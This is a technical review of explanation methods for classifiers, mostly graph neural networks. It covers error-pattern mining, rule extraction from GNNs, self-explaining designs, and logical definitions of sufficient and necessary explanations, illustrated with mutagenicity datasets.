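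PREMISE chooses patterns as a set, using the principle of minimum description length. The best set is the one that allows the shortest message telling someone which words occur in which questions, given that they already know which questions the model got wrong. The message must include a description of the patterns.

Suppose there are 100 questions, half of them answered wrongly, and that "how" and "many" occur together in 20 questions and nowhere else. There are C(100, 20) ways to choose 20 questions from 100, so specifying where a word occurs takes log₂ C(100, 20) bits. The sender can do this for each word, or send the pair as one pattern, separately for the wrong and right answers:

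```
two separate words:             2 × log₂ C(100, 20)           = 137.7 bits
one pattern, all 20 wrong:      log₂ C(50, 20) + log₂ C(50, 0) = 45.4 bits
one pattern, 10 wrong, 10 right: 2 × log₂ C(50, 10)            = 66.5 bits
```

A pattern shortens the message most when it occurs only in wrong answers. Describing the pattern adds about 10 bits per word for a vocabulary of 1,000 words, plus some smaller terms. This added length discourages redundant patterns. For example, once the message includes "how many", a separate pattern for "how many are" would save little.

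However, the pattern also shortens the description a lot in the last case, where it has nothing to do with errors, because words that go together compress well. PREMISE therefore also requires a p-value below 0.01 on Fisher's exact test, which excludes such pairs. It doesn't correct this test for the number of patterns it tries, and relies on the length of each pattern's description to exclude patterns that arise by chance.

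The greedy search starts with single words and repeatedly adds or merges whichever pattern shortens the message most, until no change shortens it further. It considers words as alternatives only if a separate model rates their meanings as similar. It isn't guaranteed to find the best set of patterns, but on artificial data with 1,000 features it recovered the planted patterns almost perfectly, while two subgroup discovery programs did much worse.

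### Two case studies

Hedderich and colleagues first applied PREMISE to two systems that answer questions about images, Visual7W from 2016 and LXMERT from 2019. Both are old, so the results mainly illustrate the method. Visual7W chose the right answer from four options 54% of the time. Its error patterns included "how many", questions about colour, "on top of", and "what does … say", which often requires reading a sign. LXMERT also had trouble with counting, but PREMISE found no error patterns about colour or position for it. Hedderich and colleagues suggest that LXMERT handles these questions better, though measuring its accuracy on them would give stronger evidence than the absence of a pattern.

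The patterns for correct answers were useful too. Visual7W was nearly always right when asked who took a photo, because the answer was nearly always "photographer". It also did well on questions about the time on a clock, but usually because the expected answer was a marker for an unknown word. High accuracy on these questions is therefore weak evidence that the system can recognise people or read clocks.

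In the other case study, a model trained to find names of people, places and organisations in one collection of texts had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.93 on that collection but only 0.61 on OntoNotes, a broader one. PREMISE described the errors with 190 patterns. Anchors, a method that explains predictions one at a time, produced 4,100 and took several days.

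Some of these patterns came from how the data was labelled. "Wall Street" and the possessive "'s" appeared because the two collections label them differently. "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel" appeared because OntoNotes includes Bible passages with unlabelled names. The model may have identified these names correctly and still been marked wrong.

Hedderich and colleagues then took the top 50 patterns, drew five training sentences containing each, and trained the model further on them. Over 20 repetitions, the average score rose to 0.67, compared with 0.62 with randomly drawn sentences. So the patterns help to find useful training sentences, though part of the gain could come from learning OntoNotes' labelling conventions. A comparison with randomly chosen sentences that the model gets wrong would have been a harder test.

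### Features of text without fixed wording

Word patterns miss differences that have no fixed wording, such as a sarcastic tone. Another option is to use features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's internal vector for a piece of text as a combination of a few features from a list of many thousands. Recording which features are active anywhere in each text gives a table of ones and zeros, and support, growth rate and the other measures apply as before. The two groups compared might be right and wrong answers, or the outputs of two different models.

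With so many features, some will separate any two groups by chance. Suppose the list has 30,000 features and each group has 200 texts. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/30,000, or about 0.0000017. A feature that never occurs in one group must occur in at least 19 texts of the other to pass a one-sided Fisher test.

People usually name a feature by reading texts in which it is strongly active, and the name may not fit texts in which it is only weakly active. If the features come from a language model that processes texts another model generated, a feature that separates the groups describes a difference between the texts. It doesn't show that the model that generated them has such a feature.

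### Groups of active units

Activation rules are patterns mined from the activity of a classifier's own units. *What Does My GNN Really Capture?* (Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, 2022) mines them from a GNN with three layers, each of which gives every atom a vector of 20 numbers, one per unit. A unit counts as active at an atom if its number is above zero. A rule has the form "if these units are active at the same atom, the GNN tends to predict this class". The units correspond to the words in PREMISE, and the labels are the GNN's predictions.

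The score favours rules that are surprising, short and specific to one class. It starts from a background model, which gives the probability that each unit is active at each atom, based only on how often each unit is active and how many units are active at each atom. Suppose a rule has two units, each with a probability of 1/4. Finding both active is worth 2 + 2 = 4 bits of information. If this happens in 100 molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagens and 10 that it classifies as harmless, and the two classes are equally large, the score is:

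```
(100 × 4 − 10 × 4) / (0.6 × 2 + 1) = 163.6
```

The denominator penalizes length, adding 0.6 for each unit and 1 for the rule itself. After accepting a rule, the method updates the background model so that the same finding is no longer surprising and the next rule has to add something new. This procedure comes from an earlier system, INSIDE-GNN. In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations* (2022), Kamal, Vincent and colleagues point out that INSIDE-GNN's exhaustive search is slow, and they test two faster approximate searches.

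A rule such as "units 3 and 17 are active" means nothing to a chemist, so it must be represented as a graph. DISCERN, the method of Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues, builds a small graph one edge at a time to match the rule's units as closely as possible, with a bonus for realistic bonds. For two rules associated with mutagens, it produced parts of known toxic structures. One of its graphs had a hydrogen atom with two bonds, which is chemically impossible.

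Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues compared DISCERN with a miner based on gSpan. The miner compared the neighbourhoods of atoms where the rule's units were active with those of other atoms. For the same two rules, its best subgraphs had a weighted relative accuracy of 0.12 and 0.14, so by the identity given earlier, their support must differ by at least 48 and 56 percentage points between the two groups. DISCERN's graphs matched the units more closely, as expected, since it searched for a close match and the miner didn't. But the miner's subgraphs show what accompanies the activity in real molecules, while a generated graph may activate the units in a way that real molecules rarely do.

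Kamal and colleagues suggest starting from a real molecule instead. They take the molecules that activate the rule, pick the one with the smallest average distance to the others, and search it for the part that best matches the rule. This guarantees a realistic result. However, the most central molecule is typical of its group, and its most typical part may be a carbon ring that is just as common outside the group.

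Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues tested the rules by removing the atoms where a rule was active. In their mutagen dataset, this lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.18 for removing the parts that GNNExplainer selected. On the AIDS dataset, removing the rule's atoms lowered the probability by 0.18, but keeping only those atoms lowered it by 0.77. A single rule was therefore far from enough to produce the prediction on that dataset, and they conclude that explanations probably need to combine several rules.

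The scores for DISCERN's generated graphs are harder to interpret because, for each molecule, the method selected the available graph that did best on the two removal tests, and the reported results come from those same tests. For both kinds of score, the edits changed the molecule rather than the network's units. Testing whether the network uses a group of units would require switching them off and seeing whether the prediction changes.

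### Explanation views

*View-based Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents GVEX, which looks for the parts of graphs responsible for a GNN's prediction of a class the user chooses. The GNN must give each part on its own the same label as the whole graph, and must give a different label to what remains when that part is removed.

Many parts may pass, so GVEX selects those whose atoms have the most influence. It measures how much each atom's final vector would change if another atom's input changed slightly, then counts the atoms that the selected ones influence by more than a set amount. The score is also higher when the influenced atoms have varied vectors. A greedy search adds one atom at a time and reaches at least half the best possible score. A faster version, which processes the atoms one by one as they arrive, reaches at least a quarter. These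 guarantees apply only to the score and don't show that the explanation is right.

GVEX then summarises the selected parts with a smaller set of patterns that together cover all their atoms. Patterns of single atoms could do this, so GVEX also tries to cover as many bonds as possible. On Mutagenicity, the patterns missed about 2% of the bonds. The selected parts and their patterns form an explanation view, which the user can search, for example to find every harmless molecule that contains a given pattern.

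Chen and colleagues tested GVEX on seven datasets, including molecules, discussion threads, proteins and software. They measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell when they removed the part each method selected, and how much it fell when they kept only that part. GVEX beat four other methods on both measures, except on the Mutagenicity dataset, where it didn't have the best score for removal. It also processed 100,000 molecules in about eight hours, while the other methods needed more than a day.

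GVEX doesn't require its patterns to distinguish the classes. A pattern from the view for mutagens may also occur in the view for harmless molecules, so the user still has to compare its support in the two predicted classes. In one example, Chen and colleagues found that the patterns behind the prediction "harmless" were known toxic structures. The GNN might be at fault, or the search might have selected parts of the molecules that happened to contain these structures.

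### A MUTAG rule, step by step

GVEX gives a list of patterns but doesn't show how the GNN combines them. In *GRAPHTRAIL* (2024), Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues try to turn a GNN's predictions into a formula that joins patterns with "and", "or", "not" and "exactly one of". For each atom, their method, GraphTrail, builds a tree of the messages that reach it over the GNN's three layers, with the atom at the root. Atoms with identical trees always get identical vectors, so GraphTrail only has to consider these trees instead of every possible subgraph.

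Take a nitro group on a carbon ring in MUTAG, where the graphs leave out hydrogen atoms. The tree for one of its oxygens is:

```
O
└─ N
   ├─ C ── N, C, C
   ├─ O ── N
   └─ O ── N
```

The starting oxygen appears again because the paths can backtrack. This tree reaches only as far as the ring carbons next to the one that holds the nitro group, so it is the same for most nitro groups on carbon rings. Since all the molecules in MUTAG are nitro compounds, the tree's presence can hardly distinguish the classes.

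The nitrogen's tree reaches one bond further. In nitrobenzene, the ring carbons on either side of the nitro group have two neighbours each. In 1-nitronaphthalene, which has two fused rings, one of these carbons belongs to both rings and has three neighbours, so the nitrogen has a different tree. In 2-nitronaphthalene, the nitro group is one position further along, and the tree is the same as in nitrobenzene. A single tree can record both a nitro group and something about its surroundings.

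GraphTrail then ranks the trees by Shapley value, which Potin and colleagues used for subgraphs. This value measures how much the GNN's performance changes when the GNN pools only the atoms with certain trees. GraphTrail defines performance as how well the GNN predicts the true labels, which is a strange choice for a method meant to explain the GNN's own predictions. A tree that causes systematic mistakes would rank low, even though it strongly affects those predictions.

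Finally, GraphTrail searches for a short formula over the top trees that matches the GNN's predictions, and draws each tree as the neighbourhood that most often produces it. On MUTAG, the formula combines ring structures with a nitro group. Most of the separation between the classes must come from the rings or the exact surroundings of the nitro group. The formula also can't represent how many times a structure occurs, so it can't express the rise in confidence with each additional nitro group that *GNNInterpreter* found in the GNN it explained.

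GraphTrail's fidelity score is the share of test graphs for which the formula and the GNN give the same label:

| Dataset | GraphTrail | Formula over random trees | GLGExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 82% | 68% | 74% |
| Mutagenicity | 72% | 55% | 62% |
| NCI1 | 72% | 54% | 57% |
| BAMultiShapes | 87% | 54% | 48% |

In BAMultiShapes, an artificial dataset, graphs in one class contain exactly two of three motifs (a house, a grid and a wheel), and graphs in the other contain none, one or all three. GLGExplainer, an earlier method, builds its formula from explanations of single predictions. Armgaan and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published results on Mutagenicity. They found that the code that generated those explanations excluded training graphs without the expected NO2 or NH2 groups, which made these groups look more important than they were.

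The MUTAG test set has about 38 molecules, so at 82% fidelity the formula disagrees with the GNN on about seven. Always answering "mutagen" would probably agree with the GNN on about two thirds, the share of mutagens in the dataset. Such a baseline is most clearly needed for a graph attention network on BAMultiShapes, where GraphTrail's fidelity was 100%. That network's accuracy was 50%, so it had most likely given every graph the same label, and any formula that is always true would match it perfectly.

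### Rules that can replace the network

LogicXGNN also extracts rules from a trained GNN, but it uses the network's internal vectors to do so. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Logic Rules from Graph Neural Networks*, describe the following steps:

1. Train a decision tree to predict the class from the GNN's vector for the whole graph. The tree picks out a few informative units and a threshold for each.
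2. Give every node a code that combines the shape of its neighbourhood with a one or zero for each informative unit, depending on whether the node's own value reaches the threshold.
3. Record which codes occur in each training graph that the GNN classified correctly.
4. Train another decision tree to predict the class from these codes. Its branches are the rules.
5. Translate the codes into properties that people can read, such as the type of an atom or its number of neighbours.

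On Mutagenicity, the resulting rules included a nitro group on an aromatic ring and a carbon with three chlorines, which chemists also regard as a warning sign. The method took 104 seconds, while GraphTrail took five and a half hours.

Geng and colleagues call the rules functionally equivalent to the GNN, but their main results give accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with the GNN. Accuracy only limits how far the two can differ. With two classes, the rules and the GNN disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. They disagree least if their errors overlap as much as possible, and most if their errors never overlap:

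| Dataset | GNN accuracy | Rule accuracy | Possible disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 80.5% | 90.0% | 9.5–29.5% |
| BBBP | 81.6% | 83.6% | 2.0–34.8% |
| Mutagenicity | 76.3% | 77.8% | 1.5–46.0% |
| NCI1 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 0.3–47.7% |
| IMDB | 71.0% | 65.0% | 6.0–64.0% |

BBBP records whether molecules enter the brain from the blood, and IMDB contains networks of actors. The rules for BAMultiShapes are much more accurate than the GNN, so they must disagree with it on at least 9.5% of the graphs. This disagreement is a flaw in an explanation of the GNN, although the higher accuracy would be useful in a classifier. Step 3 makes disagreement more likely because it leaves out every training graph that the GNN got wrong.

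The translation in step 5 can also change a rule. In an example with five small graphs, the extracted rule puts a graph in class 1 if some node has exactly two neighbours. Geng and colleagues restate this as "the graph has a cycle", which they find closer to how people see the graphs. The two rules agree on all five graphs, but they disagree on a chain of three nodes, because its middle node has two neighbours and the chain has no cycle.

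One way to avoid the mismatch is to drop the GNN and use the rules as the model. *Beyond Message Passing* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with SymGraph, which gives each node a code based on the exact shape of its neighbourhood and the features at each position. It then counts the codes in the graph and classifies the graph with a decision tree over these counts. A rule can therefore require at least two nodes with a given code, which GraphTrail's formulas can't do. SymGraph is more accurate than self-explaining GNNs and trains 10 to 100 times as fast, using only a CPU.

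The decision tree is a complete account of how SymGraph classifies a graph, although a large tree may be hard to read. Another version combines many trees, so it predicts better but is somewhat less transparent. SymGraph is a different model from the GNN someone may already be using, so it can't explain that GNN's decisions.

### Patterns learned with the classifier

GraphOracle keeps a GNN but trains it together with the patterns that are supposed to explain it. In Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies*, the method first collects subgraphs by taking random walks through the training graphs. The GNN turns each graph and each subgraph into a vector, and GraphOracle computes how close they are:

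```
similarity = exp(−(distance between the vectors)² / 2θ²)
```

The constant θ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Each graph becomes a list of similarities, one for each subgraph, and further layers predict the class from this list. An extra term in the training loss encourages each subgraph to be clearly associated with one class. GraphOracle then uses the weights in the last layer to rank the subgraphs for each class.

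Liu and colleagues tested the method on six datasets. It was more accurate than an ordinary graph isomorphism network on MUTAG (91% compared with 88%) but less accurate on Mutagenicity (76% compared with 82%). To check the explanations, they removed the similarities for the quarter of the subgraphs that differed most between the classes. The probability of the true class fell by 32 percentage points on MUTAG and 21 on Mutagenicity. When they kept only that quarter, the probability hardly changed. For two earlier self-explaining GNNs, ProtGNN and PGIB, removing the top patterns lowered the probability by less than two points on both datasets.

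This is good evidence that GraphOracle's predictions depend on those similarities. But the test changes the list of similarities, not the molecule. A molecule's vector can be close to a subgraph's vector even if the molecule doesn't contain the subgraph, so the result doesn't show that the prediction depends on the subgraph's presence. The ranking has a further problem for the molecular datasets, where GraphOracle uses two layers after the similarities and the first one mixes them. A weight in the last layer then applies to a mixture of subgraphs rather than a single one.

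On MUTAG, the top subgraph for mutagens was NO2, and the top one for non-mutagens was a carbon chain without it. Both classes consist entirely of nitro compounds, so the presence of NO2 can't be what distinguishes them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless count the result as a success because they take the presence of NO2 to be the true explanation. GraphOracle may have picked up the number of nitro groups or something correlated with that number, but the picture of a single NO2 doesn't show which.

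*Subgraph Concept Networks* (Magister, Norcliffe and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent design, in which the network uses subgraphs to make its prediction. The network divides the nodes of each graph into a few overlapping groups, processes each group separately, and gives each an importance score between 0 and 1. It predicts the class from these scores, so a user can see which groups contributed. But the network passes messages between neighbours before it forms the groups, so a node's vector can carry information from outside its group. A group's importance may therefore partly reflect nodes that the explanation doesn't show.

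### Different rules with the same predictions

A rule could agree with a GNN on every graph in a dataset and still not describe what the GNN computes. In BA-2Motif, the house, the triangle and a 26th edge may all occur in the same graphs. If so, a rule based on any one of them would have 100% fidelity to a GNN that classifies every graph correctly.

The same problem affects how GraphTrail draws its patterns. Armgaan and colleagues acknowledge that replacing a subgraph in the formula with any other that produces the same trees doesn't change the fidelity. This can matter to a chemist, because a drawing of fused rings could stand for a tree that also occurs in molecules without fused rings. For example, naphthalene has two fused rings, and biphenyl has two separate rings joined by a bond. If the graphs leave out hydrogens and bond types, a carbon shared by naphthalene's two rings has the same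 three-layer tree as a carbon at either end of the bond that joins biphenyl's rings.

Armgaan and colleagues see this as a dilemma, because a formula over trees is closer to what the GNN computes but people find subgraphs much easier to understand. In *Beyond Message Passing*, Geng and colleagues go further and argue that explanations fitted to a finished model are inherently unfaithful. That seems too strong, because one can test a fitted rule on graphs that weren't in the dataset. For BA-2Motif, one could take a graph with a five-node ring and add an edge to its random base without creating a triangle. The graph then has 26 edges but still no triangle or house. If the GNN predicts "house", the triangle and house rules are wrong about this graph, and the edge count becomes a more plausible explanation.

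## Sufficient, necessary and missing patterns

Even when we know which rule a model follows, it can still be unclear which part of a graph explains a particular prediction. Suppose a model classifies a molecule as a mutagen whenever it contains a nitro group, and a certain molecule has two. Either group is enough for the prediction, but removing only one doesn't change it. If a molecule has no nitro group, the model predicts "harmless", and no part of the molecule seems to be the reason.

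Azzolin, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs*, compare three definitions of an explanation that treat such cases differently. Let G be the graph and R a subgraph of it:

1. R on its own gets the same prediction as G, and no smaller subgraph of G does. They call this a trivial explanation.
2. Every subgraph of G that contains R gets the same prediction as G, and no smaller part of R has this property. This is a prime implicant, a term from logic.
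3. R is both sufficient and necessary. Changing the rest of G leaves the prediction the same, and changing R alters it.

A trivial explanation only has to get the same prediction from the classifier on its own as the whole graph does. For a prime implicant, the prediction must also stay the same when any combination of the graph's remaining parts is added back. In the published version of the paper, Azzolin and colleagues call trivial explanations "minimal explanations".

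Trivial explanations matter because many self-explaining GNNs aim for them. Such a network has an extractor, which selects a subgraph, and a classifier, which predicts the class from that subgraph. In one common design, training mainly minimises this quantity:

```
classification error + λ × (edges selected / edges in the graph)
```

The constant λ sets how strongly training favours small subgraphs. Suppose the extractor fully keeps or fully drops each edge, and the classifier gives every graph its true label, even when the graph is a fragment of another. The classification error is then minimal, so training can lower the total only by making the extractor select fewer edges. The total is lowest when the extractor selects the smallest subgraph that still has the right label, which is a trivial explanation. Azzolin and colleagues prove the same result for a second family of training objectives,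 which limit how much information reaches the classifier.

### Degrees of sufficiency and necessity

*Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* had already asked for explanations that are both sufficient and necessary. Azzolin and colleagues measure each property by making random changes to the graph, such as deleting edges, and recording how often the predicted label changes:

```
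Suf(R) = exp(−a)        a = chance that changing the rest of G changes the label
Nec(R) = 1 − exp(−b)    b = chance that changing R changes the label
```

The degree of faithfulness is the harmonic mean of Suf and Nec, 2 × Suf × Nec / (Suf + Nec), which is 0 if Nec is 0. Suf is 1 if no change to the graph outside R matters and 0.37 if every change does. Nec ranges from 0 to 0.63, although Azzolin and colleagues write that it reaches 1. The highest degree of faithfulness is therefore about 0.77. All these scores depend on which changes one allows, and that choice causes a lot of trouble in practice.

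### Rules that ask for a motif

For a rule of the form "the graph contains this motif", every trivial explanation of a positive prediction is also a prime implicant. The smallest subgraph that the rule accepts is a single copy of the motif. The rule also accepts any larger part of the graph that includes this copy, because that part still contains the motif. No smaller part of the copy guarantees the prediction, because the rule would reject it on its own. With only one motif, every prime implicant is also a trivial explanation, because it is a copy of that motif and all copies are the same size.

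Azzolin and colleagues prove that trivial explanations are prime implicants for any rule that requires only that certain nodes exist and relate to each other in a certain way. This includes rules about missing edges, but for those the result depends on what counts as a subgraph. Take the rule "two atoms have no bond between them" and the chain A–B–C, which satisfies it because A and C aren't bonded. If a subgraph may leave out bonds, the atoms A and B without their bond are a trivial explanation. Putting the bond back gives A–B, which doesn't satisfy the rule, so this explanation isn't a prime implicant. This problem doesn't arise if a subgraph has to keep every bond between the atoms it includes.

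### Two rules with the same explanations

Trivial explanations can be useless for rules that concern the whole graph. Azzolin and colleagues compare the rules "there is an edge" and "every node has an edge". The rules differ, since a graph with one edge and one isolated node satisfies only the first. But on any graph that satisfies both, the trivial explanations for either rule are the single edges, each with its two end nodes. Someone who saw only these explanations could not tell which rule the model follows, even after collecting them over many graphs. A class-level method that builds on explanations of single predictions, as GLGExplainer does, can therefore have the same problem.

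Prime implicants do distinguish the two rules. On a triangle, the prime implicants for "there is an edge" are the three single edges. For "every node has an edge", they are the three pairs of edges, because a single edge leaves the third node without one. More generally, two rules with the same prime implicants on all graphs also have the same trivial explanations, because a trivial explanation is itself a graph, and when that graph is the model's input, its prime implicant is the whole graph.

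Prime implicants can be large. One for "every node has an edge" must reach every node, so in a graph with 1,000 nodes it needs at least 500 edges. Prime implicants are also hard to find, because confirming one can mean running the model on every subgraph that contains it. A molecule with 30 bonds has more than a billion sets of bonds to consider.

Requiring necessity makes explanations even larger. If a graph has ten edges and the rule is "there is an edge", a single edge has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0, because removing it leaves the other nine. Only the set of all ten edges has a necessity above 0. The single edge also has a degree of faithfulness of 0, even though it's hard to think of a better explanation.

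R has some necessity exactly when it overlaps every prime implicant of the prediction. If R does not overlap one of them, that prime implicant stays intact however R is changed, so the label stays the same. If R overlaps all of them, what remains after deleting R does not guarantee the label, so some way of deleting all or part of R changes it.

### Redundant, alternative and cancelling patterns

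The table applies these definitions to five invented cases. The last column lists each group whose removal alone would change the prediction.

| Rule for "mutagen" | The molecule has | Prediction | Trivial explanation | Prime implicants | Necessary groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitro group | Two nitro groups | Mutagen | Either nitro group | Each nitro group | None |
| Nitro group or fused rings | Both | Mutagen | Nitro group | Nitro group; fused rings | None |
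| Nitro group and no carboxyl group | Nitro group only | Mutagen | Nitro group | Nitro group | Nitro group |
| Nitro group and no carboxyl group | Both | Harmless | Any single atom | Carboxyl group | Carboxyl group |
| Nitro group | Neither group | Harmless | Any single atom | Any single atom | None |

A pattern can have a low necessity score because the molecule contains several copies of it, as well as because it is irrelevant. Suppose each random change deletes each nitro group in R independently with probability 1/2. In the molecule with two nitro groups, if R is only one of them, its necessity is 0 because the other group preserves the label. If R is both, the label changes only when both are deleted, which has probability 1/4, so the necessity is 0.22. When R includes every nitro group in the molecule, the necessity is 0.39 for a molecule with one group and 0.12 for a molecule with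 three.

The result is different for a rule that counts, such as one requiring at least two nitro groups. In a molecule with exactly two, the pair is the trivial explanation, and each group is necessary. This may be closer to what happens in MUTAG, where every molecule has at least one nitro group.

Redundancy also occurs within a motif. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that if part of a motif is enough for the right prediction, an explanation method shouldn't be expected to find all of it. In BA-2Motif, for example, a method that highlights only the triangle in the house motif may be right about the model even though it misses the other two of the house's five nodes.

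When two patterns are alternatives, the trivial explanation is the smaller one. A nitro group has three atoms and a pair of fused carbon rings has ten, so the rings never appear as the explanation for a molecule that has both. A user who looked only at such molecules would conclude that the model ignores fused rings. Generating a typical graph for the class doesn't fully solve this problem, because one graph may show only one alternative. *GNNInterpreter* suggests repeating the generation from different random starting points, which can produce different graphs if the model has learned several patterns.

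Prime implicants also have a weakness when one group cancels the effect of another. If a carboxyl group cancels the effect of a nitro group, a molecule with both is harmless, and the prime implicant correctly identifies the carboxyl group. The trivial explanation could be any atom, since any atom on its own is harmless. But for a molecule with only the nitro group, both definitions return the nitro group, as they would if carboxyl groups had no effect. The absence of a carboxyl group is part of the reason for the prediction, but a subgraph can't show it. The definition of prime implicants on graphs also considers only combinations of parts the molecule already has, which rules out adding a carboxyl group.

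### Sufficient and complete reasons

Tables of yes/no features record absences, so they don't have this limit. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) uses prime implicants to explain classifiers that take yes/no features. In its example, a college admits applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of a previous application, a high grade average (GPA), or work experience.

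Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his GPA isn't high. His admission has two sufficient reasons, each of which guarantees the decision whatever his other features are:

```
passed the exam AND applied before
passed the exam AND has work experience
```

The complete reason joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either applied before or has work experience. The exam appears in both of his sufficient reasons, so it is necessary, and changing that feature alone would reverse the decision. Susan passed the exam and has a high GPA, but she is a first-time applicant without work experience. The decision on her has only one sufficient reason. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for cases like hers, where a single set of features is both sufficient and necessary.

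The complete reason handles alternatives better than any single pattern. For the molecule with a nitro group and fused rings, it is "nitro group or fused rings", which includes the larger pattern. For the molecule with a nitro group and no carboxyl group, the sufficient reason is "nitro group and no carboxyl group", which includes the absence. A feature left out of a reason about a table could take either value. Leaving a part out of a subgraph usually means deleting it, so a subgraph can't distinguish a part that must be absent from one that may be present or absent.

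In *Logic for Explainable AI*, a later tutorial, Darwiche (2023) calls the college's whole rule a trivial explanation because it would be the same for every admitted applicant. The complete reason is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and uses only the applicant's own features, joined by "and" and "or". It therefore leaves out the high GPA that Greg doesn't have.

This restriction can be too strict when features have more than two values. In an example from the tutorial, a decision tree diagnoses a disease in Rob, who has diabetes, is underweight and has blood type A. The complete reason is that he has diabetes and type A blood. A more general kind of reason can group values, so it can also show that a diabetic whose weight isn't normal would get the same diagnosis with any blood type except O. In a molecule, the same approach could give "a chlorine or bromine atom here"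 where a complete reason would mention only the chlorine.

Necessity is also more complicated when features interact. Darwiche and Hirth describe a classifier that outputs yes if Z is present along with both or neither of X and Y. For an instance with all three features, removing either X or Y alone changes the answer. Removing both leaves the answer unchanged, but for a different reason, so testing X and Y only as a pair would wrongly suggest that neither matters.

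These definitions require the classifier to be written as a logical formula. If the formula has a suitable form, computing the complete reason takes time proportional to the formula's length. A trained GNN doesn't come with such a formula. Rules that describe the network, like those of LogicXGNN, can give different predictions from it, so a correct complete reason for the rules may be wrong for the network.

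### Classes without a pattern

In the last case in the table, the molecule is harmless because it has no nitro group. Every part of it also lacks a nitro group, so every part gets the same prediction, and both the trivial explanation and the prime implicant shrink to a single atom. That atom could be a carbon in one molecule and a chlorine in another. The harmless molecules may have nothing in common except that they lack a nitro group.

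Models do learn rules like this. *DT+GNN* (2022) presents a GNN built from decision trees, so people can read how it decides. Trained on graphs that each contain either a house or a cycle, it learned to recognise only houses and treated cycles as "not houses". It would presumably classify a graph with neither motif as a cycle. In an ordinary GNN, the same behaviour can come from a bias term, a constant that the network adds to a class's score for every input. If the bias alone decides the prediction, no part of the input should count as important. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* notes that an explanation method then cannot find the cycle, because the model never used it. *GNNInterpreter* found no special pattern for non-mutagens, which would fit a model that predicts that class by default.

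For these classes, adding something to an instance can change the answer. Attaching atoms to a molecule without a nitro group can change the answer to "does it contain a nitro group?" from no to yes. If the molecule already has a nitro group, attaching atoms elsewhere leaves the answer at yes. One part of a molecule can therefore be enough to show that a pattern is present, but showing that it is absent requires checking the whole molecule.

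Logic expresses this with negation. The condition for "mutagen" is that *some* part of the molecule is a nitro group, and the condition for "harmless" is that *no* part is. Another way to write the rule is with a stated default:

```
if the molecule contains a nitro group and no carboxyl group:  mutagen
otherwise:                                                     harmless
```

The explanation for a harmless molecule is then the condition that failed. One molecule may be harmless because it has no nitro group, and another because it has a nitro group but also a carboxyl group. When the model has only partial information about a molecule, "harmless" is a provisional answer that would have to change if a nitro group were found.

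Listing absences can make an explanation very long. If any of 30 fragments is enough to make a molecule a mutagen, the only sufficient reason for "harmless" is that all 30 are missing. The default explanation is easier to read because it can refer to the list. Choosing a foil with only one of the fragments also shortens the answer.

### How common motif rules are

Azzolin and colleagues defend small subgraphs as explanations for tasks that depend on the presence of a motif, which they argue are common in practice. For example, chemists keep databases of fragments that indicate toxicity, and much of the research on explaining GNNs assumes that a motif determines the label. If a single nitro group is enough to make a molecule a mutagen, highlighting that group is a short and correct explanation. If the molecule had several nitro groups, requiring the explanation to be necessary as well would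 just make it worse.

This argument works well for the class that has the motif, but the other class often has no motif of its own. Even in BA-2Motif, the houses contain the ring, so a ring distinguishes the ring class only when there is no house.

The argument also assumes that the network has learned the right rule. On MUTAG, the three self-explaining GNNs that Azzolin and colleagues tested were only 78% or 79% accurate. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) report in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* that, without the assumption that the classifier labels every fragment correctly, such networks can reach the lowest possible loss with explanations unrelated to how they classify.

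### A second channel for counting

Some rules are simple to state but almost impossible to show as a subgraph. An example is the rule "at least as many red nodes as blue nodes", applied to a graph with 60 red and 40 blue nodes. A single red node is a trivial explanation. A prime implicant needs 40 red nodes to match the 40 blue ones, and there are about 4 quadrillion ways to choose them.

The 2025 paper therefore proposes dual-channel GNNs. One channel is an ordinary self-explaining GNN, which looks for motifs. The other adds up the features of all nodes and applies a linear classifier to the totals. If the features record each node's colour, the totals are the numbers of red and blue nodes, and we can read the weights as a rule about these numbers. A small network combines the two channels and learns how much to rely on each. During training, Azzolin and colleagues push each channel's output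 towards 0 or 1, so that the combining network uses the channel's answer rather than subtle differences in its confidence.

They tested the design on three artificial datasets. The table gives the accuracy with GSAT, an existing self-explaining GNN, in the motif channel:

| Dataset | What determines the class | GSAT alone | Both channels | Motif channel off | Counting channel off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
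| RedBlueNodes | Whether red nodes are at least as numerous as blue | 99% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| TopoFeature | Whether there is a cycle and at least two red nodes | 99% | 100% | 50% | 60% |
| GOODMotif | A house, a five-node ring or a "crane" | 93% | 93% | 34% | 93% |

The network relied on the right channel each time. It gained little accuracy, because GSAT alone was already nearly perfect on the two datasets that involve counting. The benefit is that its rules are readable. On RedBlueNodes, the weights for red and blue were equal and opposite, which is the true rule. On TopoFeature, with a different GNN called SMGNN in the motif channel, the counting channel's average threshold was 1.23 red nodes, which means it responded to at least two. When the combining network could use the channel's confidence, the average threshold was 0.17, so the rule read from it was wrong even though accuracy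 was still 95%.

Dual-channel networks were also more accurate on some unfamiliar graphs. When the TopoFeature graphs grew from at most 80 nodes to 250, SMGNN's accuracy was 55% alone and 93% with the second channel. GOODMotif has two such tests, in which the motifs attach to different base graphs. The second channel raised SMGNN's accuracy from 65% to 82% in one and lowered it from 62% to 43% in the other.

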